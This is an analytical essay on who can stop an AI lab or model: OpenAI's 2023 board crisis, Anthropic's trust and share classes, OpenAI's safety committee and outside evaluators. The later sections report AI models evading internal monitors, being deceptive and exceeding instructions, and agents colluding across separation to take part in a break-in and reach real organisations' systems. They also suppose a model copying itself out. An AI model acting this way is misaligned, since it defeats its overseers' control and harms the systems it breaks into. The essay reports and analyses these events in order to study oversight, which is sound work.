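The two sides agreed terms on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board and accepted an investigation into his conduct. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined it. The other three directors who had voted for the dismissal left. Shear had served for two days. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reported that he had threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

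### Legal authority without staff, money or computers

The directors reversed the dismissal without a court order or shareholder vote, because other people could withhold almost everything OpenAI needed to operate.

Staff mattered most, and Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable. Without it, several hundred people would have had to find new jobs and give up OpenAI shares they had not yet fully earned. Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the team, including compensation for those shares, at roughly $25 billion. Employees could therefore expect to move together and lose little money. Nadella later testified that he had not wanted this outcome but preferred it to the staff going to competitors.

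The employees also had money at stake if Altman stayed away. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. His dismissal put the sale at risk, though it went ahead after he returned. Nobody can tell how many people signed for that reason, but a director trying to win over the staff was asking some of them to risk a very large payment because of an unexplained accusation.

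The directors had legal authority over the weights, but OpenAI's models ran on computers owned by Microsoft, which was also offering to hire its staff. Microsoft's 2019 investment had come with exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. With a couple of dozen employees left, the board could still have refused to release a new model, but it could hardly have trained one. Depending on what Microsoft's licence allowed, the board might have been able to stop the existing models only on OpenAI's own service.

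The board made its position worse by explaining so little. The directors kept the dismissal secret beforehand because they feared that Altman would block it. That reason no longer applied by Friday afternoon, yet they still gave employees no example they could judge for themselves. Explaining was difficult partly because so much of the evidence came from Murati. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed, and said of her reluctance to take a side that "she didn't realize that she was the wind." The directors had chosen their most important source to succeed Altman without making sure that she would defend the decision.

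The confusion over who was in charge could have been dangerous. On Sunday evening, the interim chief executive said she had rehired Sam Altman, whom the board had dismissed, while the board was about to replace her. If an engineer had received an order that night to copy the weights to another company's computers, they would have struggled to know whose approval counted. A partial freeze, agreed before any dispute, would have spared the engineer that decision.

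### The review and the trial

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board, which also added three new directors.

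The finding is compatible with both sides' accounts, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to. But nobody released a full written report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. Some evidence suggests they were not simply his allies. When Altman proposed the arrangement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected that it was "too risky" to leave Altman's future to someone as unpredictable as Summers.

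The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled the board. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, because Musk had brought his claims too late. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, had assumed that Musk's version of the facts was true. He had told jurors that a non-profit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that it should not tolerate evasion of a safety review even if the model turns out to be safe.

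The lawsuit mattered mainly because it made the messages and depositions public. In one exchange, on 21 November 2023, Altman asked Microsoft's leaders about possible directors. GeekWire described an unredacted copy in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". GeekWire also reported from the court that Nadella testified he had objected to Greene and another candidate because of their ties to competitors. He said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that OpenAI could have ignored it. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in March 2024.

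### Capture, incompetence or a useful check

Each side has reason to suspect that the other had captured the board. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever questions that linked Toner to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker she had been associated with. Its former head is married to Anthropic's president. Toner had also published an article in October 2023 that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever had found the article close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her from the board. The merger talks add to the suspicion, although they took place after Altman's dismissal. Sutskever opposed the talks and had spent a year wanting Altman out, so a plot on Anthropic's behalf would not explain his vote.

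The case that Microsoft captured the board afterwards is somewhat stronger. Microsoft, an investor with no board seat, helped choose directors whose job was to put the mission ahead of investors. Still, it did not get everything it wanted. Smith accepted Summers despite misgivings, and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat. The exchange is good evidence that Microsoft influenced who joined the new board, but not that it continued to control the board's decisions.

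Incompetence explains the collapse better than capture does. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors left much of the evidence untested, and they did not secure their chosen successor's support or prepare Microsoft and the staff for the news. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". In the directors' defence, they believed Altman would retaliate, and consulting more widely before the dismissal could have given him time to stop it. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner later complained that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her.

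The board may have been right to fire Altman even though it handled the firing badly. Two senior executives who worked closely with him had complained of his dishonesty, and both stood by their criticisms under oath more than a year after leaving the company. Sutskever testified against his financial interest, since he still held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He said he changed sides in November 2023 to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026), which is different from saying he trusted Altman again.

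The same distinction weakens the claim that employees corrected a bad decision. They had good reason to object to how the board was behaving. Executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner had replied to the effect that this would be consistent with the mission. Her reply is defensible in principle, because a non-profit created to make AI safe should be willing to close a dangerous lab. But closing OpenAI that Monday would probably have sent most of its researchers to Microsoft, where no non-profit board could oversee them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter for this reason.

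But hardly any of the signatories had seen the memo. Many had money at stake, and Toner has said that some feared retaliation if they did not back Altman. So although their signatures are strong evidence that they wanted OpenAI to survive, they are only weak evidence that Altman had been honest with his board. The signatories stopped the directors from breaking up the company, and showed future boards that directors who dismiss a popular chief executive could lose their seats. Campbell came to worry that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones, and OpenAI later dissolved both of its teams working on long-term risks. It has since added a safety committee, and it restructured in 2025.

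### When a lab needs fewer people

The employees won because OpenAI could not work without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab of 770 people needs 600 to train and run its models. It fails if 171 leave. If AI took over so much of the work that 20 people were enough, 751 would have to leave. At OpenAI, 23 people did not sign the letter threatening to quit. In a highly automated lab, those 23 might have kept the lab running, provided they had the right skills and access.

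A board might welcome automation, since it could dismiss a chief executive without facing the threat of mass resignation that defeated OpenAI's directors. But automation would help a defiant chief executive at least as much. If AI systems did the work and followed his instructions, he would need only a few loyal employees to carry on after his dismissal. The outcome might then depend on who could still log in to the lab's systems. A board that expected to use its legal power would have to arrange in advance for someone outside the chief executive's control to cut off his access to the models as soon as it voted.

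Automation would not weaken the suppliers of money and computers in the same way. A lab that replaced researchers with AI would need more computing power, and its cloud provider could settle a leadership dispute by deciding which faction could log in. Microsoft might then be able to influence the outcome without the job offers it had to make to hundreds of people in 2023.

The directors would also lose witnesses. OpenAI's board learned of the alleged deception because Murati and Sutskever had seen troubling things and kept screenshots. With fewer senior people, the board would have to find such evidence in records of the chief executive's instructions to the AI systems, and it would need access to those records that he could not withdraw. The remaining employees could still raise the alarm, but they would need formal rights to be heard, such as a protected route to the directors or a vote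 on who sits on the board, because a threat to resign would no longer worry anyone.

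## Trusts and special shares that choose the board

Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but whoever elects the directors can replace them. At most companies, shareholders elect the directors, with one vote per share. Several AI companies have changed this rule so that the people who supply most of the money do not choose most of the directors. These special votes determine who appoints and removes the people with authority to stop a model, but simply holding one does not give anyone that authority.

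### Votes without ownership

A company can issue several classes of shares with different rights. Suppose a founder keeps 10 of a company's 100 shares and sells the other 90. If every share carries one vote, the founder has 10% of the votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each, the founder has 100 votes against the investors' 90, a majority of about 53%, but is still entitled to only 10% of the profits.

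Technology founders often ask for special shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Among all companies newly listed that year, 41% had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

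At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Elon Musk controls most of the votes at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Each can elect the directors who supervise him and could replace a board that tried to dismiss him. These companies are unlikely to suffer a deadlock like OpenAI's in 2023, but their directors offer little protection if the founder himself misuses a model.

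### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' interests. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors must also consider the people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

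The law does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest. A board can defend delaying a model at a cost of billions, or releasing it because the revenue will pay for safety research. Delaware's courts will generally accept either decision if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in it and made a choice that a sensible person could approve.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and at a listed company they must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by a model cannot bring this claim, though they may have others. According to a TechCrunch report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the status protects Anthropic's board from lawsuits by angry investors over AI safety decisions that do not put shareholder value first. This protection makes it easier for a board to choose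 caution, but does little to restrain a reckless one.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with five classes of shares. Two of the classes have only one share each, and whoever holds those two shares decides who sits on the board.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
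| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five trustees who should have no financial interest in Anthropic. They choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Before appointing a trustee, they must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security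 think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The founders' special share gives them control of the general vote even though they own little of the company. Dario Amodei owned about 2% before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, and can do so without losing any say over the special share. Any four of the seven co-founders can direct that share (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

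If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a candidate, 60% of the founders' votes do too. The outcome then depends on the Class A shareholders, although Amodei has some extra influence among them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities have irrevocably given him the right to vote their shares.

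The special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the founders in the arrangement. The founders can also choose to end their control ten years after the listing, according to the TechCrunch report that 凤凰网 summarised. The trust's share has no expiry date.

According to the same TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four board seats is a "designated" seat. If the trust nominates someone for it, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees. The other three seats don't require this approval, but the trust needs all four for a majority on the seven-member board.

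These rules became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus. Four days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, had criticised the trust for operating under undisclosed terms. Outsiders still can't see how the trustees deliberate, or what the founders and trustees have said to each other in private about when either would use its powers.

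### If the trust wanted to dismiss the chief executive

If the trustees concluded that Amodei was concealing a dangerous fault in a model, they could not dismiss him themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. They also could not remove him from the board, because the general vote fills his seat. They would need four directors to vote to dismiss him.

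loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who had chosen each director shortly before the listing. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

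With six directors on the board, the three the trust chose could at best tie with the others. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own job. But a tie would still leave him in office, so to remove him the trust would have to fill the empty seat or win over one of the other directors.

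From there the dispute could go through four steps. The times are estimates, because Anthropic has never had to follow this procedure.

1. **Ask the directors to act.** If four of them agree, the board can dismiss Amodei at a single meeting, perhaps within a day or two. The directors could hardly surprise him as OpenAI's directors surprised Altman, because Delaware law allows a company's board to act without a meeting only if every director consents.
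2. **Replace directors who refuse.** The trust can replace the holders of three seats without anyone else's approval. This might take days if it has candidates ready, and months if it doesn't. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October, more than five months after he left.
3. **Secure the designated seat.** If the trust needs to change this director, the nominating committee can refuse and call an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so one of the people judging the trust's choice would be the chief executive's sister. Organising a fair vote among thousands of employees would probably take one to several weeks.
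4. **Defend the dismissal.** The founders cannot reverse it through the general vote, which fills only three seats. Amodei could challenge it in court, where even an urgent case might last weeks. He would still be a director, and the staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

The trust can shorten the third step by removing the designated director for misconduct, which does not need the committee's approval. But it would then have to nominate a successor, and the committee could send that choice to the employees.

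The vote gives Anthropic's employees a formal say. They can block one appointment and keep working, whereas OpenAI's employees in 2023 could reverse their board's decision only by threatening to quit en masse, which could have destroyed the company. Anthropic's employees might also side with the trust, especially if it showed them the evidence, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. But many of them own Anthropic shares, which could lose value in a fight with the founders. They also work with the founders every day, and most may never have met a trustee.

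Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. This is true of the designated seat, and therefore of any dispute in which the other six directors split evenly, but it does not mean the founders can control the board in every case. If the designated director already agrees with the trust, no vote takes place. If Razavi or a successor in one of the general seats agrees with the trust, it may not need the designated seat.

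### If the founders wanted to weaken the trust

Suppose the founders want to release a model and the trust's directors keep objecting. The founders could try to change the charter to remove the trust's power to elect directors, but a determined trust could block them indefinitely. Delaware law normally requires the board to propose such a change before shareholders vote on it. The founders would win the general vote, but the trust's directors could refuse to propose the change. A change that harms the special rights of one class also normally needs that class's consent, and the trust holds the only Class T share.

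The founders would have a better chance of persuading the trustees or getting them replaced. Trustees serve one-year terms, and three who sided with the founders would be a majority even if all five seats were filled. The founders have no vote on new trustees, but the nominating committee must be given notice, so Daniela Amodei and her colleagues have time to object before an appointment takes effect. This could take up to a year, and outsiders might notice only that a trustee had stepped down.

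The founders could act faster by keeping the trust from filling its fourth seat. The committee could reject each nominee for the designated seat, and the employees could back each rejection. Every round might take weeks, during which the board could split three to three. If the new charter still lets the chief executive break ties, he would have the deciding vote on a disputed release until the seat was filled. The founders need the employees' support for this, which would be harder to keep if the trust nominated someone the staff respected.

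Only the voting trustees, Anthropic, the holder of the founders' share and certain outside shareholders can sue if somebody breaks the trust agreement. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, an outside shareholder or group of shareholders must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep that stake throughout the case. Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion when it filed, so such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars. Somebody who first bought shares at the listing cannot qualify before November 2027. Amazon and Google cannot qualify through their Class N shares, which carry no votes.

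The rule makes sense as a defence against investors who would use lawsuits to push the trust towards profit. But it relies on the trustees, the company and the founders not all failing together. If the founders won over the trustees while one of them ran the company, everyone with an automatic right to sue would be on the same side. The remaining shareholders would need a year and an enormous sum to challenge them.

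After the founders' control ends, the trust will continue until 85% of the ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw and the board approves, according to 凤凰网's summary. The board will also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. If the trust's share passes to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors must still follow the charter's public-benefit provisions.

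### The OpenAI Foundation's simpler power

In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). OpenAI confirmed this power in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, who therefore has some means of holding the company to it.

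This power is broader than that of Anthropic's trust and probably faster to use. The foundation does not have to share the board with founders or risk losing an employee vote over a crucial seat. If its directors agreed, they could replace the company's whole board in one decision. They might then face the same threats from staff and suppliers as in 2023, but the company's board could not veto its own replacement.

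The weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If they approve a dangerous release as company directors, the foundation relies on them to reconsider their own decision. A misleading briefing from the chief executive could deceive both boards at once. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

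OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. Both can judge a dispute without having voted on it as company directors, but they cannot replace the company's board unless other foundation directors join them.

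Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who argued that OpenAI's directors are "not really constrained any more" than they were in 2023. He complained that directors charged with protecting a mission can harm both investors and the mission, as he thinks OpenAI's did when safety-minded directors and researchers left after the failed dismissal. His example supports his point about poor judgement, but it is a weaker argument against giving such people power, since the directors failed in 2023 largely because they could not make their decision last.

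### Patience, and who checks the trustees

The main argument for these structures is that they let a company lose money for a good reason. An investor who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any director without the founders. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the listing, but their Class N shares give them no vote in board elections. Amodei could therefore announce a pause in November 2026 without worrying that shareholders would vote him out.

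Founder control has not generally been bad for investors either. Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Special shares may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them.

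Special shares protect a company from investors' votes, but not from running out of money. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could survive a pause of some months, though a longer one could be harder. Google can tie some of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out those targets in the contracts it published, so outsiders cannot work out how much a pause might cost. Zinner notes that there is no evidence that a supplier has used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic.

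Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. If the company could not pay its bills during the delay, the directors' right to refuse gives them much less power than it appears to.

Critics of Anthropic's trust worry more about who the trustees are than about money. The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees have chosen new ones since. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker. He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Both seem true, because the founders have good reason to choose people who share their aims, and such people may be slow to believe that the founders have abandoned those aims.

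Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees of October 2026 made their names in global health, national security, economics and physics, which partly supports the objection. They may be good judges of character, which matters when choosing directors. But if the chief executive and the head of safety disagreed about whether a model was hiding its abilities, the trustees would need expert advice from someone other than those two.

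An outside body could address some of this by nominating one or two trustees, but people who wanted to influence Anthropic would try to capture that body. Electing a trustee would require deciding who should vote. For now, the trust's independence depends on the trustees having no financial stake and being willing to upset people who may have recommended them.

### Using the power within hours

Electing directors is a slow way to control a model. In an emergency at night, trustees would have to learn of the danger, agree on what to do and persuade the directors. The directors would then have to instruct the chief executive, who would instruct the engineers. If the chief executive refused, the trust would have to start replacing him, which would take much longer. By then the model could have copied itself elsewhere, or somebody could have stolen its weights.

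A disputed release also might not reach the board. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on risk assessments and the resulting plans for developing or deploying a model. Frazier had not seen any explicit rule requiring them to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The board supervises both officers, but it may have to intervene on its own initiative.

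The trust has one power that works more quickly, because it only has to withhold its approval. When Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely by arguing that the model adds little to the risks other companies' AI already poses, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report, and a trustee's silence doesn't count as approval. This requirement can help prevent a rushed release, but it doesn't help anyone stop a model that is already running.

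loops reported that the charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice gives the trustees a chance to ask their directors to block the transfer, provided they have enough time and enough directors, but it doesn't give the trustees a veto. If a transfer of control can't be reversed, even a few days' warning could be valuable.

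Otherwise, the trust's influence in an emergency depends mostly on what it did beforehand. A chief executive who expects the board to hold him to account may order the model stopped before anyone asks. The trust can also choose directors who understand the models and will answer the phone at night, and encourage them to give the engineers on duty standing permission to stop a model. The trust also needs to keep all four of its board seats filled, because three directors cannot outvote the others.

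## Safety committees and outside inspectors

Labs also have bodies that look closely at particular models, which the directors elected by a trust may never do. These bodies usually review a model's test results before its release. The best documented is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Two state attorneys general made its powers a condition of the company's restructuring, and its chair has testified under oath about its work.

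### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after the previous board failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. The first four members OpenAI announced were Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so Altman was helping to advise his own supervisors about his own decisions.

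Altman left the committee that September, Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

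A major release goes through four stages:

1. Staff test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees from different departments, assesses the risks and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, as OpenAI (2025) described it.
3. The leaders decide whether they want to go ahead.
4. They brief the committee on the safety tests. It can ask for more evidence, require changes or hold the model back.

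The committee also receives reports on how models behave after release.

### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object when it restructured in October 2025, and both attached conditions. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the safety committee belongs to the non-profit foundation, not to the company the foundation controls. The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board and not on the company's, but may attend all of the company board's meetings.

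The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must usually balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same conditions.

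The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. OpenAI must notify California before materially changing that authority.

The committee therefore answers to the foundation's board, while the attorneys general monitor from outside. If executives ignored an order to hold back a model, the foundation could replace the company's directors, or California could sue over the memorandum. Either would probably take too long to prevent a release planned for the next morning.

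Both states also wanted a director besides Kolter who would sit only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano appears to have filled that place in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He can judge a technical argument without relying on executives to explain it. He is staying on as a government adviser but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluation, so the government loses some of his expertise.

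### What the committee has stopped

In November 2025, Kolter said that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until the company had taken certain precautions (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter answered six months later, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, quotes his testimony that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, its requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays. Kolter said that the company had not pushed back.

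The committee has used its power to delay models, but outsiders do not know which ones, for how long or why. It has not publicly cancelled a release. The lack of resistance from executives could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, should have been the hardest case for OpenAI's safety committee. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

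OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) argued that the safeguards were good enough. In tests with prompts designed to bypass its guardrails, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also targeted off-limits systems in 56% of tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, while Astra never did. The company restricted access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities and added monitoring that could interrupt it. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

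Neither document mentions the committee. Under the attorneys general's conditions it should have had a say, but outsiders cannot tell whether it approved readily, demanded changes or had doubts. It also had no settled standard to apply. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had meant to add them before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August.

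In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, treats the cancellation as the company's own decision and does not mention the committee.

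A safety committee that seldom stops a model may still be working well, because staff who expect it to reject a model have a reason to withdraw the model first. But people outside the lab would have trouble telling it apart from a committee that nobody listens to.

### Models that stay inside the lab

The committee's authority over internal deployment is uncertain. Under the California memorandum, it oversees safety in "model development and deployment", which is broad enough to cover training and internal use. But the memorandum explicitly lets the committee halt only a release, and letting a lab's own researchers use a model may not count as a release. The committee might be able to restrict internal use by requiring a safeguard or withholding its approval, but that depends on the unpublished contract and on what OpenAI counts as a safety and security matter, which it has not explained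 publicly.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why this matters, because it happened during internal testing. According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack.

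Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation. Part-time directors could hardly have made the 27 June decision themselves, but they could have insisted beforehand that someone monitor every such test, with orders to stop it if the agents broke out. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

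OpenAI has since tightened its internal checks. A model must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, and the company monitors all of the model's activity afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, likewise lists alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment. The safety overview for Astra does not identify who can override a failed evaluation. If a research executive can, the check depends on that person's willingness to accept a delay.

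The law adds little pressure here. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking it, but it mostly concerns models offered to outsiders. The Preparedness Framework does cover internal deployment, but Not For Private Gain questions how firmly OpenAI is committed to the parts of that framework missing from the newer policy.

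### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic leaves more to its executives. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on risk, and only some risk reports need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither a staff complaint nor an outside review requested by the trust suspends a decision.

Google DeepMind has relied on internal councils, including its own AGI Safety Council and a compliance council at Google. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, one or more of these councils reviewed and approved the response plan if a model reached a warning threshold. Several people therefore shared the decision, but they all worked for the same company, and an employee who thought a council was wrong could appeal only to Google's management.

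OpenAI's arrangement is the strongest of the three on paper, because people outside the company's management can overrule the chief executive on any release. Anthropic's is probably the fastest. None of the three gives an ordinary safety researcher the right to appeal to an independent body before a model goes into use.

### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Altman committed OpenAI to the same on 12 September. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work. It does not report that either of them made the same promise.

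The access could be valuable because labs have missed serious problems in their own tests. After OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. It eventually found four cases in which Claude models had got into the live systems of real organisations. An evaluator with access to the records might have found them earlier.

Anthropic has since brought in evaluators from three outside organisations. At OpenAI the promise ran into trouble within weeks. In October the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, and two colleagues. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which had helped investigate the July break-in. In an open letter to the committee, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they feared the company would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors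 could see. They also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise, which suggests that the arrangement was still unsettled a month after he made it.

Even if a lab fully keeps such a promise, its evaluators may have no power to stop a model. Seeing a problem, warning others about it and stopping the model are separate abilities, and different people hold them.

| Who | What they can see | Whom they can warn | What they can stop |
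|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at a lab | Models and test results in detail | Managers, and sometimes directors | Whatever their managers allow |
| OpenAI's committee | Briefings, and what the company's board receives | The foundation's board | Releases, and perhaps internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Much of what employees see | The lab, and the public if their contract permits | Nothing, unless the lab agrees |
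| Government testers without legal powers | The models that a lab gives them | The lab, ministers and the public | Nothing |

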